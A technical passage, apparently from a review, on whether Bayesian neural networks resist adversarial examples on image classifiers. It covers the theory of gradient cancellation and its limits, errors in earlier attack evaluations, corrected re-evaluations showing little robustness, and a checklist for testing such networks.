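The cancellation theorem shows that, at a point on the data manifold, the prediction averaged over the exact posterior has zero gradient in directions that leave the manifold. This describes only the centre of the $\epsilon$-ball, but an attacker can succeed with a misclassified input anywhere in the ball. Inferring that a network is robust requires several more assumptions, most of which fail for real image classifiers.

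### A flat point can have a steep neighbourhood

A slope describes a function only at a single point, so a zero slope at an input does not guarantee that nearby inputs get the same class. If a classifier's output were $1 - 100b^2$, where $b$ is the distance from the manifold and the sign gives the class, the slope would be zero at $b=0$, but the class would change once $b$ passed 0.1.

The two-point example avoided this problem because its mean kept its sign however far the input moved vertically. That is a property of the squared-exponential kernel and not a consequence of the theorem. Take instead an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no biases. Its kernel depends on the angle $\theta$ between two inputs:

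$$K(x,x') \propto \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\left(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right)$$

Give it a training point at $(1,0)$ with target 1 and another at $(-1,0)$ with target −3, and let the sign of the output decide the class. The posterior mean above the first point is then

$$m(1,b) = 1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\left(b - \arctan b\right)$$

The slope at $b=0$ is zero, as the theorem requires, but the mean turns negative at $b \approx 2.8$. This perturbation isn't small, at almost three times the length of the input, but the theorem gives no distance within which the answer must stay the same.

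PGD with a random start begins away from the flat point. On MNIST it first moves each of the 784 pixels by a random amount of up to 0.3, a total Euclidean distance of about 4.8 before the attack clips pixels to their valid range. Because the manifold has few dimensions, nearly all of that displacement points off it. In the two-point example, a start only 0.1 above $(0.5, 0)$ already has a vertical slope of −0.064. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so it takes the same step as it would on a slope a thousand times steeper. Plots by Bortolussi and colleagues for the infinite-width limit of a ReLU network also show an orthogonal slope that is zero on the data line and non-zero away from it.

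FGSM starts at the flat point, but a tiny gradient with informative signs is enough to guide it, and the cross-entropy loss easily produces such gradients. Suppose a linear classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, which corresponds to a score of 13.8. The loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by the remaining probability, here one millionth. If the absolute components of the score gradient add up to 200, those of the loss gradient add up to 0.0002, which would look like zero on a plot. FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ still lowers the score by 20, and the probability of the true class falls to 0.002. A small loss gradient is therefore poor evidence that the prediction is stable.

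### Curved data break the cancellation

The later proof requires the data to lie in a linear subspace. We can see the effect of a bend by adding a third training point to the two-point example, at $(0,1)$ with label $+1$. The data might then run along the horizontal axis and hook back over the top. Near $(0.5, 0)$, the vertical direction still points off the manifold.

Solving for the weights gives 0.731 on $(1,0)$, −1.582 on $(-1,0)$ and 1.313 on $(0,1)$. The first two points are level with $(0.5,0)$ and contribute no vertical slope. The third contributes

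$$1.313 \times e^{-0.625} \approx 0.703$$

The posterior mean at $(0.5,0)$ is 0.834, so this slope is steep. An attacker who moves the input down by 1 cuts the mean to 0.237 without changing its sign. Drawing more posterior samples wouldn't remove the slope, because the exact mean has this slope.

Bortolussi and colleagues' argument for approximate cancellation on curved data depends on distant training points having little influence. We can check this in the example by moving the third point further up.

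| Height of the third point | Vertical slope at $(0.5, 0)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.001 |

The argument holds for this kernel because its length scale is 1, and a bend three or four length scales away hardly matters. The ReLU kernel above is much less local. The covariance between two inputs of equal length at right angles is $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the covariance between identical inputs. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can't be more than a right angle apart, because no product of their pixel values is negative. Every training image therefore has at least that much covariance with a test image of the same length. The weights $\alpha_i$ might still cancel the influence of distant images, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

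*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measures how close image data are to a linear subspace. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. For MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% and 216 account for 95%.

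That is a large reduction, but the theorem requires the subspace to contain all of the variance, and this one contains 95%. A typical image therefore lies off the subspace by about $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 22%, of its distance from the average image. The bigger problem is that digits fill only a thin, curved part of the 153-dimensional subspace. An attacker can move an image away from the digits while staying in the subspace, and the theorem doesn't cover those directions. It applies exactly only to directions in which the training images don't vary, such as the brightness of border pixels that are always black.

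The proof also breaks for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, when their kernel gives unequal weights to the products of pixel values. Bortolussi and colleagues say in a footnote that their result holds for these networks too, because the kernel differs only in these weights. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the data, so that $v = (1,-1)$ is orthogonal to the data, and let the kernel be $g(x_1x'_1 + 2x_2x'_2)$. Its slope along $v$ is $g' \cdot (x'_1 - 2x'_2)$, which equals $-x'_1 g'$ and is generally not zero. Cancellation still holds for pixels that are always black, but not for linear subspaces in general.

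### Approximate posteriors and finite averages

The reflection argument gives exact cancellation at any width for a fully connected network on linear data. For curved data, the theory requires the infinite-width limit, and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to that limit.

The results in both papers also require the true posterior. Mean-field variational inference keeps part of the symmetry. For a pixel that is always black, the Kullback–Leibler term pulls the distribution of its first-layer weights back to the prior, so their effects still cancel. For a subspace at an angle to the pixel axes, the posterior weights are correlated, which independent Gaussians can't represent, so cancellation is approximate at best. Bortolussi and colleagues add that variational inference often underestimates uncertainty, which makes the BNN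 behave more like a single network.

Monte Carlo dropout fares worse, for a reason that follows from a theorem by Melamed and colleagues about single trained networks. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and $d$ inputs, trained on data in a linear subspace by adjusting only the first layer. The orthogonal part of the weights, left over from the random start, gives the output a slope off the subspace. If $\ell$ dimensions lie off the subspace and $k$ hidden units are active at an input $x_0$, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ the orthogonal gradient of the network's output satisfies

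$$\left\|\nabla^{\perp} N(x_0)\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 784 inputs, a 153-dimensional subspace and half the units active, the bound is 0.45. Applying dropout to the hidden units of such a network produces masked copies that all share the same leftover weights. Averaging the raw scores over all masks gives back the full network, including its slope, so the slope does not cancel.

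Melamed and colleagues also prove that small adversarial perturbations exist in these directions, and that one perturbation works on many inputs. Their proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With 784 inputs, no network with more than three hidden units meets this condition, so the result applies only to networks that are very narrow for their input. The bound on the gradient does not have this restriction.

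They show that starting from smaller random weights, or adding an L2 penalty on the weights, makes the network more robust off the subspace. An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Under this prior, the leftover weights are zero at the peak of the posterior because they don't help to fit the data, so a single network at that peak is flat off the subspace without averaging. A comparison meant to measure the benefit of averaging should therefore include an ordinary network trained with weight decay.

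A real BNN also averages a finite number of networks. Suppose 600 pixels never vary in the training data, and a sampled network's slopes along them are independent with standard deviation $s$. An attacker who changes all of these pixels by 0.1 can shift one network's score by about $48s$. Averaging 50 networks divides the typical slope by about 7, but changing all 600 pixels can still shift the average score by about $6.8s$. This works only if the attacker knows which 50 networks will make the prediction. If the BNN draws new ones each time, only a slope common to the whole posterior helps the attacker.

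### Random wide networks

An infinitely wide network with random Gaussian weights is a draw from a BNN's prior, so theorems about random networks are relevant to a BNN's individual members, but not to the BNN as a whole.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest change of class. With high probability, this distance is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the size of the input, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of input values. The bound holds for any $\ell^p$ norm, as long as the same norm measures both the distance and the input. For $n = 784$, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 3.6%.

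The constants make the guarantee far smaller than that. For 784 inputs of size about 1, a 10% chance of failure and the most favourable architecture, the formula guarantees protection only against changes that total at most 0.027 across all pixels. De Palma and his co-authors note that the constant isn't sharp, and the distances they measured in untrained networks followed the predicted scaling.

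They extend the guarantee to Bayesian inference, but their "Bayesian classifier" is a single function drawn from the posterior. They also assume that the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Averaged over all the labellings such a network could produce, a posterior draw has the same distribution as a prior draw, so the bound carries over. The argument does not cover the posterior mean or any particular labelling, such as whether each image is a seven. They also trained ordinary networks, which kept roughly the random networks' distances on MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10 the distances shrank by a factor of about three.

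*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives an upper bound on the same distance. For networks with a fixed number of layers and random Gaussian weights, a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with high probability. The step's length is at most $C/\sqrt{d}$ times the input's length, where $d$ is the input dimension and $C$ is a constant. This happens because the networks are almost linear over a fairly large region around the input. A random linear function of an input of length $\sqrt{d}$ typically has a value of about 1 and a gradient of length about 1, so a step of length about 1 is enough to flip the sign.

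The argument needs layers that are neither too narrow nor exponentially wide, and Bartlett and colleagues say the very wide case is open. If depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, the network is nearly constant, and no small step can change the predicted class. Where both theorems offer guidance, a typical draw from the prior has its decision boundary at a relative distance of around $1/\sqrt{d}$.

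Neither theorem shows how much averaging adds, but a linear classifier gives some idea. If its weights have a Gaussian prior and the data fully determine them inside a $k$-dimensional subspace, a posterior draw still has random weights in the other $d-k$ dimensions, while the posterior mean has none there. Averaging therefore shortens the gradient without changing the score on real data, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$. For $d = 784$ and $k = 153$, the factor is 2.3. That is a real gain, but an attacker can still use the 153 directions along which the data vary.

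### Even the optimal classifier can be vulnerable

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable class under the true data distribution, so no classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs. Despite its name, it has no distribution over weights. A BNN with a suitable model should approach the Bayes-optimal classifier on the data manifold as the training set grows.

However, a classifier that is optimal on the data may still not be robust. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but it can have them if the data don't. Its predictions away from the data don't affect its error rate, so they can be anything. A BNN's predictions there depend largely on its prior.

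Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the optimal classifier, and worked out when it is provably robust. Convolutional networks trained on these datasets learned vulnerable classifiers even where the optimal one was robust. Support vector machines with a squared-exponential kernel consistently learned robust classifiers, and experiments on real images showed the same trend. A support vector machine scores an input by a weighted sum of kernels, as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process does, but it doesn't average over weights. This suggests that some of the robustness of Gaussian processes may come from the smoothness of the kernel.

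The best classifier under attack can also differ from the best one on clean data. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the optimal robust classifier for two and three Gaussian classes and found a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy that grows when the classes are unequal in size.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the positive class has mean 1 and makes up 80% of the data, the negative class has mean −1, and both have standard deviation 1. An attacker who can shift positive points down by 0.5 and negative points up by 0.5 can move the means to 0.5 and −0.5.

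| Decision threshold | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| −0.69 (best on clean data) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| −1.39 (best under attack) | 13.7% | 18.6% |

If the classes were equal in size, both thresholds would be zero and the trade-off would vanish. Even when the optimal robust and ordinary classifiers have different boundaries, the two can be close, as they are in many of the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024). But standard Bayesian inference doesn't take the attacker into account, so even an exact posterior gives no reason to prefer the second threshold to the first.

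## How to attack a Bayesian network, and errors in early tests

In experiments, a failed attack on a BNN is good evidence of robustness only if the attack was competent. To check this, Feng and colleagues read the code for every paper they knew of that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not yet been refuted. Four papers qualified, one about detecting adversarial inputs and three about accuracy under attack. The team found errors in all four and reported that the apparent robustness disappeared once they fixed the errors.

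### The loss of the average and the average loss

Let $p_i$ be the probability that sampled network $i$ gives the true class, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$ over $M$ networks, which is what the BNN outputs. The attacker wants to lower $\bar p$, which means raising the loss of the average, $-\log \bar p$. Carbone and colleagues describe an attack that instead raises the average loss, which is the mean of $-\log p_i$ over the networks. It adds up the networks' loss gradients and follows the sign of the sum. Bortolussi and colleagues use the same formula.

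Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality relates the two quantities:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_i$$

The networks' average loss is never below the loss of their average prediction, but it can be far above it. Suppose nine networks give the true class a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it one in ten billion. The average loss is 2.31, about the loss from giving ten classes equal probability. But the BNN, which averages the ten predictions, gives the true class a probability of 89%. An attack on the average loss can therefore look successful when it has only made one bad network worse.

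The gradients show the same thing:

$$\nabla_x\left(-\log \bar p\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\;\nabla_x\left(-\log p_i\right)$$

The correct gradient is also an average of the networks' loss gradients, but with each network weighted by the probability it gives the true class. Networks that the attacker has already fooled therefore get little weight. They tend to dominate the unweighted average because the loss gradient grows as a network becomes more wrong.

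For example, suppose three two-class networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. Let the input be a single number $x$, and let the logit (the raw score in favour of the true class) have slope +1 in the two confident networks and −1 in the third. A network with logit slope $s$ that gives the true class probability $p$ has the loss gradient $-(1-p)s$, so the three gradients are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.95. Their plain average is +0.25, so an attacker using it increases $x$. The correct weights, 0.486, 0.486 and 0.027, give an average of −0.07, so the attacker should decrease $x$.

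| Change in $x$ | Averaged probability of the true class | Loss of the average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.459 | 0.778 | 0.824 |
| 0 | 0.617 | 0.483 | 1.069 |
| +2 | 0.659 | 0.417 | 1.660 |

Decreasing $x$ by 2 makes the BNN choose the wrong class, although the average loss falls. Increasing $x$ by 2 raises the average loss by more than half and makes the BNN more confident in the right answer.

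This mistake does little harm while the networks agree. If they all assign the true class a probability of 0.99, the weights are equal and the two gradients coincide. The same holds in the ideal limit of the cancellation theorem, where all the networks agree on real data. The gradients differ once some networks are wrong and others are right, which can happen partway through a PGD run. Averaging gradients can therefore stall an attack that has begun to work, but it is unlikely to explain by itself why an attack barely lowers a confident network's accuracy.

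### Applying the softmax twice

The softmax function turns a network's logits $z_k$, one for each class, into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Attack software written for ordinary networks takes logits and applies the softmax inside the loss function. A BNN has to average its networks after the softmax, so it outputs probabilities. Passing those probabilities to the attack software applies the softmax a second time. Feng and colleagues found this error in all the code they examined.

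The second softmax flattens everything. If a ten-class BNN is certain of the right answer, its output is a one and nine zeros, and the second softmax turns the one into

$$\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 0.232$$

If the BNN is certain of a wrong answer, the probability of the true class becomes 0.085 instead of zero. The computed loss can only range from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the true loss ranges from zero to infinity.

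Feng and colleagues say that the flattening caused by the second softmax weakens the attack. On its own, the effect should be small for attacks that use only the gradient's sign. Working through the derivatives for a ten-class prediction close to certainty shows that the second softmax multiplies the whole gradient by about 0.85, which changes no sign. The error matters more to an attack that uses the size of the gradient. Since the re-evaluations fixed several errors at once, they don't show how much each one contributed.

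### Gradients that round to zero

A more damaging problem is the rounding that Croce and Hein found to mislead plain PGD. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for one network is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

where $y$ is the true class. If the true class's logit exceeds every other by 120, each wrong class has a probability of at most $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$. The wrong classes' probabilities therefore round to zero, the true class's probability rounds to one, and the gradient is exactly zero.

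The gradient becomes inaccurate well before the gap reaches 120. Once the gap passes about 17, the true class's probability rounds to one, and the part of the gradient that would lower the true class's score disappears. The part that raises the rivals' scores remains until the gap reaches about 103, so between those two gaps the attacker follows only half of the correct gradient.

Feng and colleagues found that the networks of Carbone and colleagues produced logits so large that the gradient was zero for a large fraction of samples. Like Croce and Hein, they divided the logits by a constant (here 100) while computing the attack. In a two-class network, this reduces a logit gap of 120 to 1.2, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.23 and makes the gradient usable again. They then tested the resulting images on the original network with unscaled logits. This was necessary because rescaling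 does not change a single network's decisions but can change a BNN's by altering how much each network contributes to the average.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues ran into the same problem four years earlier, in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They used variational inference to train convolutional networks with an architecture based on that of Carbone and colleagues. The networks were so confident that the probability of the correct class was effectively 1, and they could not calculate gradients. They switched to a loss that compares the logits without applying the softmax.

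Saturation inside each network is easy to mistake for cancellation between networks, because both make the averaged gradient small. Checking each network separately distinguishes them, since the individual gradients are large under cancellation but tiny under saturation. Däubener and colleagues also found images whose gradient, computed from 100 posterior samples, was exactly zero in every entry, and suggested that this fitted the findings of Carbone and colleagues. Rounding, or the clipping in their loss function, seems a likelier cause, since a sum of 100 random gradients would leave small remainders rather than exact zeros.

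### Attacking one network with a giant step

The remaining errors are in how the attacker samples the posterior and moves through the $\epsilon$-ball. In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues trained BNNs with a penalty meant to improve robustness. Their evaluation code took each gradient from a single randomly chosen network.

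A single network's gradient combines the slope shared across the posterior, which is the only part that helps the attacker, with a slope specific to that network. Suppose the networks respond linearly and their slopes along each pixel have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. One network's gradient then has the right sign for 62% of the pixels, so an FGSM step does 24% of the damage it would do with every sign right. Averaging the gradients of 10 networks raises this to 66%, and averaging 100 raises it to nearly 100%.

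PGD can partly make up for this by drawing a new network at every step, because the random parts of the steps tend to cancel while the shared part accumulates. Däubener and colleagues gave this as the reason PGD worked well for them even with one network per step. But the steps must be much smaller than the radius. The PGD code of Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 100,000, although the budget was at most 0.3 per pixel. Each step moved every pixel to the edge of the ball and erased the steps before it, so the final image depended only on the last gradient, computed from one network at a corner of the ball. Feng and colleagues changed the step size to a tenth of the radius, so that 15 steps can move a pixel 1.5 times the distance from the centre to the edge.

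Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, had already shown the same kind of mistake in the evaluation of an adversarially trained BNN. The reported gain in robustness came from using an attack that did not account for the network's randomness.

### What the early papers reported

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each dataset at a radius of 0.1. They used 250 posterior samples per gradient and 15 steps of PGD. As a control, they ran a random attack, which shifts each pixel by 0.1, up or down at random. The table gives the share of images that the BNN still classified correctly.

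| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four cases, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. The researchers took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective, which is true, but the result also counts against robustness. An attacker may use random perturbations too, so if random signs leave only 85% of the MNIST images correctly classified, the HMC network's robust accuracy is at most 85%, even if PGD does less damage. Likewise, the variational network's robust accuracy on Fashion MNIST is at most 74.4%, and the 91.6% figure is higher only because PGD, as they ran it, was a weak attack.

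They also compared more than 1,000 networks with different architectures and settings. They measured fragility as the average of the largest change FGSM caused in any class's predicted probability. Ordinary networks showed the familiar trade-off, in which the most accurate were also the most fragile. The trend reversed among the HMC networks, where the accurate ones changed least. The trend was less clear for variational networks, though on MNIST their robustness seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

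The theory would predict this reversal if accurate networks come closer to its ideal limit. Saturation would also produce it, because when a network is very confident, the gradient FGSM uses rounds to zero and the attack doesn't change the network's predictions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it used the same kind of attack throughout. It also used different attack strengths for HMC, VI and ordinary training, so the plotted robustness levels aren't comparable across methods.

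A revised version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, from early 2024, reports lower figures. They attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, again at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and used 50 posterior samples per gradient. The HMC network resisted PGD on 86.4% of the images, the variational network on 50.8% and an ordinary network on 33.4%. The variational figure is 43 points lower than the 2020 one, which was for a different architecture.

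The HMC network's lead of 53 points over the ordinary network is the strongest surviving evidence for Bayesian robustness. The revised paper also includes the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which normally works on logits and so avoids saturation, and the result for HMC was nearly the same, 85.9%. Rounding can't explain this if the software received true logits, but if it received probabilities, as in the code that Feng and colleagues examined, the attack would have saturated like the others. The revised paper's formula still averages the gradients of separate networks, and its table no longer includes the random attack, which revealed the problem with the 2020 figures.

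Two details of the revised table also make the comparison less clear. The HMC network was less accurate on unaltered MNIST images, at 91.4% against 98.4% for the ordinary network. The table reports the share of images on which an attack is "not successful", which might include images that the network already misclassified. If so, the figures would be higher than robust accuracy.

### The re-evaluation and the radius behind each number

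Feng and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks of Carbone and colleagues with 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the average prediction. They removed the second softmax and rescaled the logits. The table compares their results with the earlier figures and gives the radius for each.

| MNIST network | Origin of the figures | Radius | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 2020 paper | 0.1 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
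| HMC | Revised paper, different architecture | 0.1 | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| HMC | Re-evaluation with corrected attack | 0.3 | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| VI | 2020 paper | 0.1 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| VI | Revised paper, different architecture | 0.1 | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| VI | Re-evaluation with corrected attack | 0.3 | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The corrected attacks broke both networks, which had correctly classified 95.9% (HMC) and 97.4% (VI) of the unaltered images. The variational network kept 51.5% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, but almost none under PGD, so a one-step attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

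However, Feng and colleagues print their results next to the original claims without giving a radius for either. The 2020 claims were for a radius of 0.1, while the appendix to *Attacking Bayes* gives 0.3 for the re-evaluation. The difference is large because a perturbation three times the size moves a linear score three times as far. The mismatch may come from the original attack code, which uses 0.3 by default. So the drop from 97.0% to 2.2% reflects both a better attack and a larger radius, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

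The re-evaluation shows that these BNNs have no useful robustness at the conventional MNIST radius, but other evidence is needed to judge whether they have any at 0.1. Feng and colleagues also trained their own convolutional and residual networks, varied the radius from near zero to the conventional value, and plotted the range of robust accuracy across settings of the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and training time. At small radii, robust accuracy varied widely with these settings and with the random seed, and the researchers saw no marked advantage for the BNNs over ordinary networks.

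Fashion MNIST allows a more direct comparison because its conventional radius is 0.1, which Carbone and colleagues also used. At that radius, Feng and colleagues' own HMC network kept 6.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with the 82.6% claimed in 2020.

The general conclusion that Bayesian inference brings no marked robustness by itself therefore still holds at small radii, but the evidence comes from other networks. Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure for the original HMC network on MNIST at 0.1, so the claim of 97% is unsupported, and nobody has measured the true value. The wide variation at small radii also weakens the revised paper's comparison, because training settings alone can make a single ordinary network and a single HMC network differ a great deal at 0.1.

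The re-evaluation of Zhang and colleagues' regularised BNN is cleaner because it compares the attacks at the same radius. Feng and colleagues trained the network with the published code, then ran both the published attack and the corrected one at a radius of 0.16, where the original paper had claimed the largest benefit, and at the conventional 0.3.

| Radius | Attack code | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
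|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Published | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | Published | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.6% | 0.04% |

Even the faulty attack reduced the network's accuracy to close to or below chance level (10% for ten classes). The corrections roughly halved the FGSM accuracy at 0.16 and reduced the PGD accuracy at 0.3 to almost zero. Feng and colleagues also say that the penalty brings no significant gain in robustness. These figures don't test that directly, because they include no BNN trained without the penalty, but the corrected accuracies are so low that the penalty could have added little robustness.

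Neither criticised group appears to have published a reply. Bortolussi and colleagues published the final version of their paper in a journal in 2025. The revised manuscript from early 2024 still reports that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks and doesn't cite *Attacking Bayes*, which came out the same year. Two papers from 2021 reported robustness for larger variational networks, but their claims can't be audited in the same way because the researchers released no code.

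### A cheaper attack through the mean of the weights

Attacking the averaged prediction properly takes many gradient computations, because every step needs several sampled networks. Däubener and colleagues proposed a shortcut for variational BNNs, in which the attacker builds one ordinary network whose weights are the posterior means, runs FGSM on it, and gives the resulting images to the BNN.

They tested this on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with 1,000 adversarial examples at each of several radii from 0.05 to 0.25. They averaged 50 posterior samples for each prediction and repeated each experiment 20 times. The shortcut matched FGSM when FGSM used up to five posterior samples on MNIST and up to seven on Fashion MNIST. It took 88 milliseconds per batch on MNIST, compared with 366 for FGSM with five samples, and 107 milliseconds on Fashion MNIST, compared with 700 for FGSM with seven.

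To see why it worked, they computed a reference gradient from 100 posterior samples for each of 1,000 MNIST images and counted how often a gradient that took less computation had the same sign. The mean network's gradient matched the reference sign on about 70% of the entries, more than gradients from 1, 5 or 10 samples did. This makes sense for a posterior with a single narrow peak. The mean network averages out the randomness in the weights before the attacker computes the gradient, so the gradient has no sampling noise.

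Attacking the mean network instead of the BNN has two weaknesses. PGD on the mean network worked worse than FGSM, because the extra steps exploited features of that network that the BNN didn't share. PGD on the BNN itself was stronger than attacking the mean network in most cases, but it needed many times more computation. With 15 samples per step, it took 8.5 seconds per MNIST batch.

The other weakness appears when the posterior has several peaks. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. If the posterior contains both versions, the mean of every weight is zero, so the mean network outputs zero for every input and has zero gradient, although both networks have a slope of 1. Independent Gaussians avoid this because they fit only one version, but HMC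 samples may include both. Däubener and colleagues tested the method only on variational networks.

Failing to find an adversarial example with this shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the BNN is robust. But any image inside the $\epsilon$-ball that fools the BNN is adversarial, however the attacker found it.

### A checklist for testing Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they found into seven recommendations, given here with the reasons for them.

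1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, and use several posterior samples for each gradient. They used 10 samples per step to attack and 100 to make the final prediction, and saw no need for more.
2. Apply the softmax once. If the BNN outputs probabilities, take the softmax out of the attack's loss function.
3. Fix the normalisation layers but leave random components such as dropout switched on. In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer rescales each image using statistics of the batch it arrives in, so the prediction depends on which other images the tester happened to include.
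4. Watch the size of the gradients throughout the attack. Gradients that vanish while the BNN is still classifying correctly point to a numerical fault.
5. Increase the radius until the model breaks. On MNIST, accuracy has to fall to about 10% at a radius of 0.5, where every digit can become the same grey. If it stays higher, the attack is at fault. The next thing to try is an attack on an ordinary network with weights taken from the posterior, or on a few fixed samples.
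6. If PGD fails, run a stronger suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Fit the attack to the way people will use the model. If users rely on the BNN's uncertainty as well as its label, the attacker should target both.

Later work has followed the last recommendation. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tests its variational BNNs with 50-step PGD, an attack on the entropy of the prediction, and PGD+, a two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues designed to cause errors while keeping uncertainty low. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) goes further by letting the attacker choose a whole target distribution for the prediction, such as one with high entropy.

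The disputed MNIST figures suggest two additions to the list. The first is a random attack at the same radius as PGD. It takes almost no computation, and if it beats PGD, the PGD result can't be trusted as a measure of robustness. The second is to report every robust accuracy with its radius and the result for an ordinary network tuned as much as the BNN.

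## Accuracy under attack by inference method

Correcting the attack code showed that particular published networks were less robust than claimed. It did not show how robust BNNs are in general, so Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs with four inference methods and attacked them alongside ordinary networks of the same design.

### Four inference methods and an ordinary network

The team used a small convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network that was too large for them to train with HMC. They attacked every network at the conventional radius for its dataset, with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. The attacks followed the loss of the averaged prediction and used 10 posterior samples per step. The first table gives the percentage of test images that each CNN classified correctly.

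| CNN | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, FGSM | Fashion MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Mean-field VI | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Function-space VI | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

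Under PGD, every network did worse than random guessing, which would score 10%. The ordinary network had the highest accuracy on both datasets, but only by about half a percentage point on MNIST and a little over one point on Fashion MNIST. The pattern was the same with ResNet-18.

| ResNet-18 | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, FGSM | Fashion MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
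|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.3 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 94.1 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean-field VI | 94.2 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space VI | 93.6 | 28.2 | 4.6 | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 93.9 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

On CIFAR-10, function-space VI kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary network kept 24.0%. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would report a gain of 20 points, but the gap was half a point after 40 steps of PGD. The ranking under FGSM also changed between datasets. Mean-field VI beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 but scored far below it on MNIST.

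Feng and colleagues summarise two positive reports from 2021 that came without code. Uchendu and colleagues found that variational inference made VGG and DenseNet convolutional networks slightly more robust. Pang and colleagues reported surprising robustness in Bayesian VGG networks. Their methods included Bayes by Backprop, which is the mean-field VI in the tables above. A weak attack could produce gains like these, but without the code nobody outside the two groups can tell whether one did.

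The few per cent accuracy that remains under PGD probably overstates the networks' robustness. Feng and colleagues did not try to drive the figures to zero and believe a stronger attack could. A RobustBench result supports this belief, since the ordinary network there scores 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius under AutoAttack, whereas their ordinary ResNet-18 kept 4.7% under PGD.

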